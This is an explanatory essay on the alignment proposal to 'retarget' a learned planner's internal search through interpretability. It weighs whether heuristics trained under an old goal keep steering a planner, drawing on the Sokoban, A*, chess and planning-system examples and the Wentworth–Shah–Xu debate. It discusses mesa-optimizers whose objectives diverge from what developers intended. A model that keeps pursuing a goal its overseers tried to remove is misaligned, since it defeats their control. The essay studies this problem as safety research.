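# Goals carried by the heuristics that propose plans to a learned search

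## How a learned planner works and what changing its goal would involve

A planner is a system that predicts what several courses of action would lead to and picks the one with the best predicted result. Chess programs and route finders work this way, as do people organising a trip. For a long time engineers wrote planners by hand. A learned planner gets some or all of its parts from training instead. An automatic process adjusts the parameters of a neural network until its choices score well, without anyone specifying how the network should plan.

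One part of a planner sets its goal by scoring candidate plans. The rest of the system determines which plans get scored, and training shaped it while that goal was in place. If someone replaced only the scoring part, the rest might still serve the old goal. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend, disagree about whether it would, and one proposal for making AI systems safe depends on the answer.

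### The four parts

Suppose a company trained a household assistant to buy the weekly groceries in as little time as possible. It can choose among three shops: a corner shop 5 minutes away, where the week's basket costs $60, a supermarket 12 minutes away, where it costs $48, and a warehouse 25 minutes away, where it costs $39.

The assistant can't score every combination of shop, day, hour and route, so a learned part, the proposer, generates a manageable number of candidates. Before any search, the proposer gives each possible plan a probability, called its prior. Most of the probability is on nearby shops because they did well in training. A pruning rule then drops any shop more than 15 minutes away, along with every day and hour for that trip, without fully examining those branches. The world model predicts the traffic, queue and bill for each remaining candidate. The assistant scores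 each prediction by a quantity called the evaluation target, which here is minutes spent, and the corner shop scores best.

Now the company decides that it would rather save its customers money, so it makes the size of the bill the new evaluation target. This is called retargeting, which changes the target and leaves everything else as it was after training. The assistant picks the supermarket even though the warehouse is 9 dollars cheaper, because the pruning rule drops the warehouse before the assistant evaluates its price.

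In symbols, let $C$ be the set of candidates that survive pruning, $W(p)$ the outcome that the world model predicts for a plan $p$, and $U$ the evaluation target. The planner returns the $p$ in $C$ with the highest $U(W(p))$. Retargeting puts $U'$ in place of $U$. If $C$ contained every possible plan and $W$ made no mistakes, the old goal could leave no trace, because the planner would simply return the best plan for $U'$. Any leftover therefore has to come in through the candidates or the predictions. (Many real searches go back and forth, using early scores to decide where to look next, so the new target gets some influence over $C$ as well. How much is a large part of the argument.)

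Trained networks are messier than this. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, analyzed a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares and can't pull them. Training rewarded the network for solving puzzles and never supplied a planning method, yet the network developed something like all four parts. It marks short stretches of path leading away from each box and back from each target, which amounts to proposing. Learned weights extend those stretches one square at a time in the direction a push would move the box, so they contain part of a world model. Obstacles produce negative values, which the same weights carry back along a bad path, erasing it. Where two paths compete, the one with the stronger activation suppresses the other. When the researchers wiped the stored values in the 59 channels that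 hold paths, the solve rate dropped by 57.6%. Wiping the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%.

The network has no separate scoring part that someone could pull out. The strength of a path's activation roughly indicates how good the path is, and the weights that extend paths also prune them. In hand-written search algorithms, the target is easy to locate. *Searching for Search*, an essay on how to find search inside neural networks, gives two examples. In Monte Carlo tree search, the target is an evaluation function, and in the route-finding algorithm A\*, it is a coordinate used to estimate the remaining distance. According to the essay, nobody yet knows what form the target takes in learned search or how it connects to the rest of the algorithm.

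### Just Retarget the Search

All this underlies a proposal that the alignment researcher John Wentworth published in 2022 in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, under the slogan "Just Retarget the Search". It responds to a worry about training. According to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a network that has to handle a wide variety of inputs may do better by searching for good answers itself than by memorising them. A network that searches in this way is called a mesa-optimizer. Nothing guarantees that its objective matches the one that training rewarded, since the two only have to agree on the training data. For example, evolution "optimised" humans for leaving offspring, but humans pursue pleasure, love and curiosity. Getting the internal objective to match the intended one is called the inner alignment problem.

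Wentworth (who posts as johnswentworth) proposes using interpretability tools, which read what goes on inside a network, to set a system's objective by hand instead of hoping that training installs the right one. He assumes that the system ends up with an internal concept for something worth aiming at, such as human values or what the user intends, and that training produces a general-purpose search inside the system. The first assumption is a version of the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that the world itself favours certain concepts, so different minds tend to arrive at the same ones. His follow-up, *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022), defines general-purpose search as a process that takes in any goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that scores well on it. Such a search is retargetable by definition, because the goal is an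 input.

Given both, the procedure is short:

1. Find the internal concept that corresponds to the chosen target.
2. Find the search process.
3. Rewire the search so that it takes the concept as its goal.

*Natural abstractions*, an entry in an online review of alignment research, describes the last step in programming terms, as finding the components that act like a utility function and replacing calls to them with calls to "user values".

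The new goal has to be connected carefully, because a search of this kind calls itself. To find a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, it first searches for a route from Los Angeles to Sacramento, and that smaller search has its own goal. In the comments under *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Wentworth specified that only the "outermost call" should get the new goal. The assistant must still be able to look for a free hour on Thursday, even though finding one isn't its final goal. He also expected that developers would have to retarget the search repeatedly during training, while it is only partly formed, so that a misaligned system doesn't appear before they retarget it.

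Wentworth likes the method mainly because, if it works, it removes the inner alignment problem entirely. It leaves open which target to choose. He guessed that "user intention" would be easier to express in a system's internal concepts than "human values", and he didn't think the method was robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be fatal. Retargeting is still the last step of his research programme in *The Plan* (2025), his yearly update, which names natural abstraction as the bottleneck. One commenter there doubted that an AI would have usable counterparts to concepts such as love or humour, which may be natural only to minds built like ours.

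Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, raised the most important objection in a comment on the original post. Shah argued that whether a system picks the best of ten plans or of a million, the result depends mostly on how those plans were generated, and changing the system's goal needn't change how it generates them. Wentworth replied that the heuristics that generate plans depend mostly on the environment and hardly on the goal. Shard theory, which holds that training produces many context-dependent influences on decisions, implies nearly the opposite.

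### Slower, less competent, or steered

Several things could go wrong after a goal swap, and they are easy to confuse. The planner might only get slower. Planners can store solutions to recurring problems, and a new goal makes some of these useless, so the planner has to work out new ones. Wentworth holds that stored solutions mostly speed up a search and don't steer it. An assistant with only this problem takes ten seconds over the groceries instead of one, but it does find the warehouse.

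It might also get less competent. A commenter under *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* imagined retargeting the chess engine Stockfish to have as many pawns as possible at some point in the game. Its tuned shortcuts for telling whether a move is likely to win wouldn't help, and neither would its table of solved endgames. On this account, the engine would play the pawn game badly because it lacked useful shortcuts, even if nothing was pulling it toward checkmate. Another commenter replied that retargeted systems would then pursue human values inefficiently but well enough, provided they didn't face much competition from systems that hadn't been retargeted. The grocery assistant could fail in the same way, because bills never mattered in its training. It may predict them poorly and overpay, sometimes at a near shop and sometimes at a far one.

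The old goal might instead steer the planner, so that the assistant's mistakes consistently waste money in ways that save time. Only this outcome supports the claim that the leftover parts carry motives. Lost speed and lost skill may be serious problems, but more computation or training can make up for them. A planner that still favors a goal its developers tried to remove is a different kind of problem, and it may get worse as the planner improves. One way to tell steering from incompetence would be to take two assistants, one originally trained to save time and the other to save fuel, and give both the same new goal. If they are merely bad at the new job, their errors should look alike rather than favor their old goals.

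That still doesn't separate a motive from a habit. The assistant that skipped the warehouse might be tracking time, or it might just have a fixed rule against distant shops. We can test this by changing the circumstances so that the habit and the old goal favour different plans. Suppose roadworks put the corner shop 40 minutes away, while a new tunnel brings the most expensive shop in town, a delicatessen across the river, within 4 minutes. The assistant has the traffic data. If its proposer only learned to favour whatever is nearest on the map, it will keep suggesting the corner shop, which now saves neither time nor money. If it ranks the delicatessen first, the proposer is still tracking time even though the assistant's job is to save money, because neither the new goal nor the habit can explain that choice. "Motive" here means only a bias that follows the old goal when circumstances change,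 and implies nothing about feelings.

The test can be more or less strict. A proposer that reads driving times off a traffic feed would pass the version above, though one could reasonably hesitate to call that much of a motive. A stricter version would add a way of saving time that never came up in training, such as a neighbour willing to collect the order, and check whether the assistant starts to suggest it. The bias becomes harder to explain as a list of habits as it adapts to more varied changes.

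The Sokoban network is an example, although nobody changed its goal. It seems to favour paths that connect early and strongly, whether or not they are short. Taufeeque and colleagues built a level with a path of 13 squares and a path of 7, then edited the network's starting state so that each path was two squares short of completion. The network chose the longer one. When they left the long path three squares short and the short path two, it chose the short one. In ordinary conditions, short paths normally connect first because the network extends paths only a few squares at a time. The trained network therefore usually takes the shortest path, which looks like a preference for short paths, especially since its training reward included a penalty of 0.1 for every step. Normal play might never produce the edited starting state, which weakens the result a little, but it is still a good reason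 not to infer a motive from behaviour in familiar conditions.

### Whether there is a search to retarget

People also dispute whether trained systems contain the kind of search Wentworth needs. Shah thought they probably wouldn't, partly because search takes more compute than heuristics and training strongly favors efficiency. After the exchange about the outermost call, Shah granted that the architecture was plausible but still expected systems closely tuned to their training domains, with search in a minor role. *Searching for Search* identifies another obstacle in transformers, the networks behind language models. Information passes through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many sequential steps the network can take to produce each piece of output. Such a network might just be a large collection of heuristics.

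In theory, the cap is fairly generous. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) constructs a transformer with $k$ layers that looks ahead $1 + 2^{k-3}$ steps in a graph, or 33 steps with eight layers, and proves that gradient training can reach this construction if the training examples are suitably chosen. Ordinary training seems to get less far. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) tested models on path-finding problems without letting them write out intermediate steps. The models discovered deeper strategies than earlier work had suggested, but fell well short of small models trained on a graded curriculum, which manage at least 15 steps almost perfectly.

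The evidence on planning in language models is patchy. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, studied Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. Given the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is", the largest model activates features for "accountant" before writing the article, and those features help cause it to write "an" rather than "a". In rhyming couplets, the models often settle on a rhyme in advance but show little sign of building the line to lead up to it. Hanna and Ameisen describe "piecemeal planning abilities" rather than one unified mechanism, and if they are right, there may be no single search to rewire. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) also finds that models that encode information about later words don't reliably use it.

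Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, found weaker evidence of planning in models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters that learned tic-tac-toe by reinforcement learning. Training raised the models' accuracy at picking the best move from at most 8% to between 27 and 76%. But internally they came to rely mainly on facts visible in the prompt, such as how far the game had progressed, and represented strategic ideas such as forks only weakly. Tic-tac-toe has only a few thousand positions, so the models may have had little need to search.

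Taufeeque and colleagues present their own network as a real mesa-optimizer, but consider it an open question whether mesa-optimizers exist among modern AI agents. The language models in these experiments are small by current standards. Hanna and Ameisen found that planning increases with size, so a negative result at 14 billion parameters is weak evidence about the largest systems.

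## The view that planning heuristics depend on the environment and hardly on the goal

A heuristic is a rule of thumb that points a search toward promising options so that it can skip most of the others. The grocery assistant's preference for nearby shops and its rule against long drives are both heuristics. If Wentworth is right that such rules mostly reflect the environment, which stays the same when the goal changes, a planner given a new goal could keep its proposer and pruning rules largely unchanged.

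### Planning by constraints

Part of the disagreement is about what people picture when they hear the word "search". Wentworth found that many who doubted his proposal had in mind what he calls "babble and prune", which means generating whole plans, throwing out the bad ones and repeating. If search works like that, whatever generates the plans does most of the work, and its biases matter a great deal. His own definition of general-purpose search doesn't require a process to compare many plans along the way, because the score is only a test of whether the finished plan is any good. The process needn't solve every possible problem either. (One commenter, Oliver Sourbut, thought this too broad, since it seems to include fitting a line to data with a formula.)

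Wentworth's example is a person planning a trip to the grocery store. There are a dozen stores around town, so location hardly limits the plan. Their calendar is nearly full, so they look there first. After finding a free slot, they pick a store near wherever they'll be before or after it. Then they remember that frozen food has to go straight home, which favours a slot at the end of the day. They may never compare two complete trips. They start with the tightest constraint, which rules out most plans at once, and leave details such as the exact route for later.

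Another commenter, Leon Lang, asked whether this only hides the guessing, since someone or something still has to go through the list of stores. Wentworth replied that guessing is fine once the problem is small. Simple arithmetic supports this. Suppose a plan involves six choices, each with ten options of which only one works. Someone guessing whole plans at random would need about a million attempts on average, but about 60 if they could check each choice separately.

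This makes Shah's picture of a planner choosing among ten or a million ready-made plans less compelling, but the order of decisions can still affect which plan results. A person who starts with the calendar may end up at a different shop from one who starts with the budget, so it matters where the heuristics come from.

### A new heuristic for every goal

One source is problem relaxation, a general method for producing heuristics. Wentworth illustrates it with a maze:

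1. Start with the full problem, which is to reach the exit without crossing a wall.
2. Ignore some of the constraints, in this case the walls.
3. Solve the easier problem. The shortest path is now a straight line to the exit.
4. Use that solution as a guide to the full problem, by exploring first wherever the straight line to the exit is shortest.

Suppose the search has reached two unexplored openings, at grid positions (3, 4) and (6, 0), and the exit is at (6, 8). The straight-line distances to the exit are 5 and 8, so the search tries (3, 4) first. If the exit moves to (9, 0), the distances become about 7.2 and 3, and the search tries (6, 0) first. The rule is still $h(s,g) = \lVert s-g \rVert$, the distance from position $s$ to goal $g$, but the ranking reverses because $g$ is one of the rule's inputs.

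Removing walls can't make the best route longer, so the straight-line distance never overestimates the distance remaining. A\* adds this estimate to the distance already travelled and extends the path with the lowest total. If it runs to the end, it is guaranteed to find a shortest path to whichever exit it was searching for, and a poor heuristic only makes it slower. Faster searches often lack this guarantee. *The DeepXube Software Package for Solving Pathfinding Problems with Learned Heuristic Functions* (Agostinelli, 2026) describes a version that gives less weight to the distance already travelled. It may finish sooner, but it may also return a longer path, so the heuristic can affect the plan as well as the speed.

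Relaxation also works well outside mazes. *The FF Planning System* (Hoffmann and Nebel, 2011) describes FF, a planner that outperformed every other fully automatic system at a competition in 2000. FF represents each action by what it requires, makes true and makes false. Its heuristic ignores what actions make false, so someone who drives to town also remains at home. If the goal is to buy milk and post a letter, both in town, the relaxed plan has three steps, and FF uses that number to estimate the work remaining. An earlier planner, HSP, would estimate four, because it treats the errands as independent and counts the drive twice.

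FF keeps the goal intact when it relaxes a problem, and makes a new estimate for every state it reaches. It also uses the relaxed plan to pick a short list of promising next actions, and prunes the rest. Its proposals and its pruning therefore both follow the current goal, which makes FF a strong example for Wentworth's view. Hoffmann and Nebel acknowledge a bias toward the examples they used during development, which came from eight standard planning domains. But this is at least partly a bias toward certain environments, which is consistent with Wentworth's view.

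The usual notation can hide how much planning heuristics depend on the goal. *Scale-Adaptive Balancing of Exploration and Exploitation in Classical Planning* (2023) points out that people usually write $h(s)$ even though the function also depends on the rest of the problem, including the goal. Retargeting a search therefore requires updating the goal in every part that uses it. If someone changed the final score but left the old goal in the heuristic, the search would keep exploring toward it.

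### One heuristic for many goals

Wentworth also expects planners to use fixed heuristics that work for many goals without recalculation. For a busy person, choosing a time slot first is a good way to plan a meeting, a holiday, a workout or an afternoon of reading. It is less useful to someone with plenty of free time. The heuristic depends on the environment but not much on the goal.

Wentworth gives two reasons to expect this pattern. First, problems in the same environment share constraints. Physics, the law, and limits on money, time and how much a person can carry apply whatever that person is trying to do. Second, very different goals tend to need the same intermediate steps, such as getting money, which is known as instrumental convergence. As a result, the same few constraints keep turning out to be the tight ones. For example, if a wall with a single gap divides a maze in two, knowing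 about the gap helps someone plan a route between any point on one side and any point on the other.

His other reason comes from natural abstraction. Distant parts of the world mostly affect each other through a few summary variables, while noise wipes out the remaining detail. For example, a distant wheat farm affects a household mostly through the price of bread, and the state of each plant hardly matters. Plans for all sorts of goals will therefore involve the same few variables, so a heuristic for handling them well can be reused.

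Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, provide some evidence for reusable heuristics. They gave language models the rules of a planning domain, such as rearranging stacks of blocks, along with two sample tasks, and asked for 25 candidate heuristics written as code. They kept the candidate that solved the most training tasks and used it unchanged on 90 new tasks in that domain. Across eight domains, the heuristics from the best model, DeepSeek R1, solved 373 of 720 tasks, while FF's heuristic solved 243 in the same planner. In the blocks domain, R1's heuristic solved 66 tasks and FF's solved 24, even though the largest training task had 29 blocks and the largest test task had 488. FF's heuristic did better in a few domains, including one where it solved 10 tasks and R1's solved 4.

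So knowledge of an environment can carry over to new goals and much larger problems. However, all the goals within a domain had the same form. A heuristic for stacking blocks into any requested arrangement might be useless for spreading them out evenly by weight. *Hierarchical Task Network Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (2026) uses a similar approach for another type of planner. The language model's first task in the prompt is to name the domain's bottleneck, much as Wentworth would advise.

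### Compact parts and searches that call themselves

Such heuristics could exist without training finding them, but Wentworth argues that training favours compact solutions. In a tiny network with ten parameters, each of which can take ten values, a method that works whenever three parameters have the right values leaves the other seven free to vary, so 10 million versions of the network implement it. Only 10,000 versions implement a method that needs six parameters to be right. Other things being equal, training is more likely to find the first method. For a planner that faces many kinds of problem, a shared set of heuristics would take up less room than a separate set for each.

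Ivan Vendrov disputed this in the comments. Vendrov understood weight decay, a common training technique, to favour small parameter values rather than short descriptions. Vendrov added that if large networks had so many spare parameters, people should be able to shrink a model like GPT-3 by a factor of 10 to 100, but in practice they managed a factor of about 2 before performance fell sharply. Lucius Bushnaq replied that a network with half its directions free would already be very easy to find, and that the freedom might lie in combinations of parameters, which nobody can simply delete. The exchange did not settle how strongly training favours compactness.

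The Sokoban network does reuse its machinery. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same kind of path-extending weights in four other networks trained separately. The original network had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, but it solved a 40 × 40 level after they made those weights 1.4 times as strong. Some of this reuse comes from the network's convolutional design, though, which applies the same weights at every square whether or not training would have favoured that.

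Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, offered an argument that doesn't rely on compactness. Systems that operate in the real world keep running into problems they've never seen, so they can't have memorised the answers. If failure is bad enough, selection will directly favour general methods. Wentworth agreed that his post had missed this.

Wentworth argues that a system trained for just one goal could still learn a search that accepts others, because a search calls itself to solve smaller problems. If a route planner's search worked only for Seattle, the planner would need separate machinery to get to Sacramento on the way, whereas a search that accepts any destination can do both. Even with a single final goal, training could therefore produce heuristics that have already worked for many smaller goals.

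This is why only the "outermost call", which receives the final destination, needs a new goal. If the destination changes from Seattle to Denver, the search no longer needs a route to Sacramento and may look for one to Las Vegas instead. The heuristics produced inside each call change too, as long as they take that call's goal as input. Wentworth also cites people's ability to do all kinds of tasks they've never done before.

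In 2022, Vendrov thought the recursion argument applied only to recurrent networks, which feed their results back through the same weights, and not to transformers. Language models that write out their reasoning do read their earlier output before continuing, which gives them a kind of loop, although a loop needn't contain a search. Despite these objections, Vendrov found relaxation a strong argument and became much more inclined to expect something like A\* inside trained systems.

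### What training would have to produce

The maze and FF examples show that heuristics can adapt to a new goal, but people designed those methods to do that. Corrêa and colleagues likewise asked for heuristics that would work throughout a domain. *Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics* (2025) instead has a language model write a new heuristic for each problem. Language models can evidently write both reusable and problem-specific heuristics when asked. Evidence for Wentworth's stronger claim would have to show that training produces reusable heuristics without anyone asking for them.

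A comparison of two puzzle solvers comes closer to testing this. DeepCubeA learns to estimate, from the current state alone, how many moves separate a scrambled puzzle, such as a Rubik's cube, from a fixed solved state. In *Specifying Goals to Deep Neural Networks with Answer Set Programming*, Agostinelli, Panta and Khandelwal built a version with nearly the same network that also takes the goal as input. To make training goals, they took random moves from a starting position and kept a random part of the description of the resulting position. The new version solved all or nearly all of the test problems, including ones with 500 randomly generated goals. They couldn't run the original on those goals because it would have needed more than a day of retraining for each.

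Adding a goal input would not by itself have made the network use the goal. If every training example has the same goal $g_0$, training constrains only the values of $h(s,g_0)$. A network that ignores $g$ can fit those examples just as well as one that uses it, and compactness might even favour ignoring it. This counts against the idea that goal-agnostic heuristics appear by default, but it doesn't refute the argument from recursion, because DeepCubeA doesn't break its problem into subproblems with their own goals. Its training therefore lacks the variety of goals that Wentworth's argument relies on.

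Even with recursion, the smaller goals might not be varied enough. An assistant trained to save time may search for the quickest road, the nearest parking space and the shortest queue, but it has no reason to search for the cheapest groceries. Its heuristics could work for every smaller goal it has had and still only help it save time. The Sokoban network shows how narrow the range can be. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that such a network forms plans even on boards with no player, which are far from its training, but those plans still connect boxes to targets. Taufeeque and colleagues also found that its weights favour straight paths over turns. Changing a box's direction means walking around it, so this preference probably saves steps, and there would be little reason for it if extra steps didn't matter.

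Wentworth's route-finding examples all change the destination, and straight-line distance still works as a heuristic when that changes. The grocery company changed what counts as a cost. Lang noticed this kind of limit when summarising the argument, writing that heuristics seem independent of the goal "at least for similar types of goals", such as reaching one city or another. The assistant's preference for nearby shops helps save time and fuel and get frozen food home before it melts, but it makes the assistant miss the cheapest shop, the warehouse. An assistant that made new heuristics for each goal could consider only price and would then put the warehouse first. If it kept the nearby-shop rule from training, it would keep missing the warehouse, however many other goals the rule served.

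## The view that efficient search is built around one objective

Rohin Shah's case against retargeting starts from the fact that a planner can examine very few of the possible plans. In the comments under *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, he gave the example of a model that can do $10^{15}$ calculations and so can't compare $10^{100}$ plans. It might compare ten, or even a million, but a million is only one plan in every $10^{94}$. Some mechanism has to rule out almost all the others before the system scores any plan against the evaluation target, and that mechanism developed while the system was training for the old goal.

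Wentworth thought this sounded like blind guessing and asked whether Shah had forgotten A\*. Shah replied that A\* has the same problem, because retargeting it means changing the heuristic as well as the goal, and even someone who knew exactly what the new goal was might not know how to write a heuristic for it. Shah thought A\* heuristics were already very specific to their setting and goal, and expected more powerful systems to need even more specialised ones. Wentworth answered that problem relaxation produces a new heuristic for each goal.

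Shah then asked what sort of system Wentworth had in mind. If the whole system is one A\* search with a single fixed goal, training never rewards a heuristic for working on any other goal. Shortcuts that only suit that goal still make the search faster, so Shah asked why training wouldn't fill the system with them. The grocery assistant's 15-minute rule is a shortcut of this kind. While the goal was to save time, the rule let the assistant avoid examining trips to the warehouse and never made it miss a better plan.

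Wentworth had a different design in mind, in which a larger system calls a search routine on one subproblem after another. Shah doubted that retargeting would work there either, because the part that chooses the subproblems and sets up the heuristics would be the part that needed aligning. Someone could extract the search routine and use it alone, but would have to tune its heuristics by hand unless the part that designs them could also be extracted cleanly. Wentworth replied that much of the choosing is itself search. Shah eventually accepted that the efficiency argument doesn't clearly apply to a search that keeps calling itself. The argument is therefore strongest for systems that only ever face one sort of goal.

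They also disagreed about whether someone with full access to read and edit an adult human's brain could easily retarget that person. Shah expected that nobody could. Wentworth thought it would basically work, though the result would be quite unlike a normal person. As evidence he listed jobs that one colleague had handled over a couple of years, including finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad in time for Christmas. He admitted that most people mostly run on stored answers. The list shows that people can search for many different things on request. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if someone replaced a person's underlying reasons, because the colleague presumably took on all those jobs for much the same reasons.

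### Stockfish and the pawns

Mark Xu, another alignment researcher, gave the Stockfish example in *All of Mark Xu's Comments + Replies* to support a broader claim. He argued that, for a fixed amount of computation, the algorithms best at pursuing an objective basically can't be retargetable in general. Stockfish's search could serve any goal, but the heuristics that make it fast are suited only to winning.

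Xu's goal, to maximise the largest number of pawns the program ever has, is a bit too easy. Each side starts with eight pawns and no move adds one, so the program already has the maximum when the game begins. A better test would be to keep as many pawns as possible until move 40. Stockfish's heuristics would then hinder the search. For example, getting a pawn to the far side of the board and turning it into a queen is usually an excellent way to win, but it uses up a pawn. A search that still examined such moves first would spend much of its time on plans that do poorly on the new goal.

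Endgame tables are an even clearer case. According to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Endgame Tablebases*, programmers calculate them in advance by working backwards through every possible position, so that an engine can look up the answer during a game. Knowing that White wins a position doesn't reveal how many pawns White could keep, so programmers would have to recompute the whole table for that objective.

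Xu doubted that equally good heuristics for the pawn goal necessarily exist. That would require something like the "strategy-stealing assumption", roughly the idea that a good strategy for one goal has a counterpart that works about as well for another. Finding them would probably require a separate learning process.

Xu also expected good heuristics to multiply a search's speed, so that a general method without them couldn't compete. In Xu's example, sorting ten cards by shuffling them at random until they are in order takes about 3.6 million shuffles on average, while the standard method, quicksort, needs about 24 comparisons. The example is awkward for Xu, though, because quicksort accepts any ordering rule as an input and sorts a list by price as fast as by name. Its advantage comes from the structure of sorting problems and doesn't tie it to one goal, as Wentworth would predict.

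### Letting a player pass

Chess engines also use null-move pruning, a rule whose dependence on the objective is harder to spot. *Verified Null-Move Pruning* (David-Tabibi and Netanyahu, 2002) gives some of the history. Until the mid-1970s, most chess programs used chess knowledge to pick a few plausible moves in each position and ignored the rest. These selective programs missed too many tactics, and they frequently lost to programs that searched every move once those programs could reach a depth of five turns or more. Null-move pruning made selective search competitive again in the early 1990s. Programs that pruned won every World Computer Chess Championship from 1992 until the paper appeared, which fits Shah's expectation that competition favours efficient shortcuts.

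Suppose an engine playing White has found a move that wins a pawn and is considering an alternative. Under the rule, the engine tests the alternative quickly by letting Black pass, which gives White two turns in a row, and searching what follows to a smaller depth than usual. If White still wins no more than a pawn with the extra turn, the engine drops the alternative, because Black should do at least as well with a real reply as by passing.

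This saves a lot of computation. David-Tabibi and Netanyahu searched 138 test positions to a depth of ten turns. When they made the passing search one turn shallower than a normal search, the engine examined about 11 billion positions and solved 71 of the tests. When they made it three turns shallower, the engine examined 0.86 billion positions and solved 65.

The rule relies on the assumption that passing is never a player's best option. This is false in zugzwang, where every legal move makes the player's position worse. Zugzwang is rare in the middle of a game but common in endgames with only kings and pawns, so engines switch the rule off there.

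Changing the objective updates part of this rule automatically. The passing search uses the engine's current evaluation function, so it will measure pawns if the engine now cares about pawns. The assumption that a turn is worth having stays as it was, and it may suit the new goal badly. Khoma and Safin (2019), in *Antichess Solver*, describe a version of chess in which each player tries to lose all their pieces. Ordinary game search still works, and they use it in their solver. But according to The Chess Variant Pages, the king is the most important piece in losing chess, partly because players often need its safe moves to avoid zugzwang. An engine that brought null-move pruning along unchanged would probably drop more good lines than it does in normal chess. (Losing chess also forces players to capture whenever they can, so the reversed goal isn't the only cause.)

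This engine would overrate its opponent's chances in positions where the opponent would rather pass than move, and so miss opportunities to force a bad move. These mistakes would lose it games of antichess, but they wouldn't make it try to checkmate its opponent.

David-Tabibi and Netanyahu also found a safeguard that takes fairly little computation. When the passing test indicates that a branch can be dropped, their engine first searches the branch one turn shallower. If the real moves are worse than passing, it has found a zugzwang and searches again at full depth. Below that point in the branch, it applies the ordinary rule without this check. On the same 138 test positions, this version solved 71 and examined 1.45 billion positions, 68% more than the fastest version but far fewer than the most cautious one. A retargeted planner could conceivably check its inherited pruning rules similarly.

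Stockfish itself can evidently serve other goals, although engineers had to adapt it for them. Multi Variant Stockfish is a version specialised for antichess and several other variants, including King of the Hill, in which a player can also win by getting the king to the centre of the board.

### An old heuristic with a new goal

Suppose a planner starts at 0 on a line of whole numbers, where each step costs 1, and its goal is to reach +10. Someone changes the goal to −10 but forgets to update the heuristic, which still measures the distance to +10.

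Expanding a position means checking whether it is the goal and, if not, listing its neighbours. A\* always expands the position with the lowest total of steps taken and steps estimated, which for position $n$ is

$$f(n) = |n| + |n - 10|.$$

Every position from 0 to +10 has a total of 10, so the first 11 expansions lead straight to the old goal. The search continues because +10 is no longer the goal. Next come −1 and +11, which both have a total of 12, then −2 and +12 with 14, and so on outward in pairs. The new goal, −10, has a total of 30, tied with +20. The 11 positions from 0 to +10 and the nine pairs after them come first, which makes 29 expansions, so −10 is the 30th or 31st. With the right heuristic, it would have been the 11th.

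The old heuristic is also worse than no heuristic, and the penalty grows quickly as the number of directions the planner can move in increases. The table shows the same calculation for an open grid, where the planner can also move up and down and the goals are 10 squares to either side.

| Heuristic | When the search reaches the new goal on a line | When it does so on a grid |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the new goal | 11th expansion | 11th expansion |
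| None | 20th or 21st | 182nd to 221st |
| Distance to the old goal | 30th or 31st | 372nd to 431st |

Forgetting the heuristic makes the search about three times as long on the line and at least 33 times as long on the grid. This supports Xu's view that losing good heuristics can make a search much longer.

However, the wrong heuristic only delays the planner. Given enough time, the planner still finds the same best route as it would with the right heuristic. A\* uses the estimates only to rank positions, so subtracting 20 from all of them would not change the search. The reduced estimates never exceed the true distance to −10, which is the condition under which A\* guarantees a shortest path.

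A tight limit on computation does change the outcome. If the planner has to stop after 25 expansions, it has expanded every position from −7 to +17 and never reaches −10. If it can then go to the expanded position closest to the new goal, it goes to −7. With a limit of 11 expansions, it has expanded only 0 to +10, so it stays at 0. Under the new goal, +10 scores worst of these positions, even though the heuristic sent the whole search toward it.

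### What would make it pursue the old goal

From specialisation alone, we should therefore expect a planner that is slow or fails. The old goal steers the planner only if the leftover parts also affect which plan it carries out. Small changes to the same example can make this happen in several ways.

The planner might have to act before the search is finished. If it moves to the neighbour with the lower total after every expansion, it reaches +10 and then moves back and forth around it forever. Under the new target, it would stop only at −10, which it never reaches. Something similar happens if the new target gives the candidates the same score. Suppose −10 scores 1 and everywhere else scores 0. After 25 expansions, everything the planner has found scores 0, and if it uses the heuristic to break the tie, it goes to +10.

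Pruning can also bias the result even with unlimited time. If the planner drops every position more than 15 steps from +10, it can't get closer to the new goal than −5, however long it searches. The grocery assistant's 15-minute rule has the same effect, wasting money in exchange for a shorter trip.

Even these failures could be habits. The number 10 is written into the heuristic, so if whatever once made +10 worth reaching moved to +4, the planner would still walk to +10. The bias would count as a motive, in the sense used here, only if it moved to +4 as well. Neither Shah's argument nor Xu's, which is mainly about performance, requires that.

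### Whether lost efficiency matters

People in the thread disagreed at length about how serious poor performance would be. Daniel Kokotajlo, who works on AI forecasting, argued that large networks trained on varied data find general techniques, and that the AI systems people worry about most are those that generalise well. Another reply was that although specialised shortcuts win on most tasks, a system made of them wouldn't be a general AI, and general systems carry most of the existential risk.

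Xu answered that even a general intelligence is much better at some things than others. People seem to be better at climbing mountains than at playing Go, and find it easier to pursue status than to build large cubes of iron. They also build specialised tools for jobs they do badly unaided, and Xu expected an AI trained to manufacture semiconductors to do the same. Training can readily produce tools for things people can measure, but it is much less clear how to produce one that estimates the long-run effect of an action on human values. A system retargeted to human values might therefore understand the concept and still be bad at promoting it.

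Kokotajlo replied that nobody was asking for equal skill at everything. Kokotajlo also didn't expect much competition from systems that people hadn't retargeted, because anyone with tools good enough to retarget one system could probably retarget all the relevant ones. Xu thought that even moderate competition would be a problem, because the gap could be far more than tenfold, and compared the situation to having only support vector machines, an older machine-learning method, while a rival has the training method behind modern neural networks.

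The size of the gap depends partly on how hard the heuristics are to replace. In the line example, changing 10 to −10 in one formula removes the whole penalty. Stockfish would need new endgame tables and probably retraining. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Wentworth offers a fallback in case trained systems turn out to have no general-purpose search. He suggests that such systems might not be very dangerous, if dangerous intelligence requires that kind of search. Xu's semiconductor example is a reason to doubt this, since a collection of specialised tools could be extremely capable in the areas it covers.

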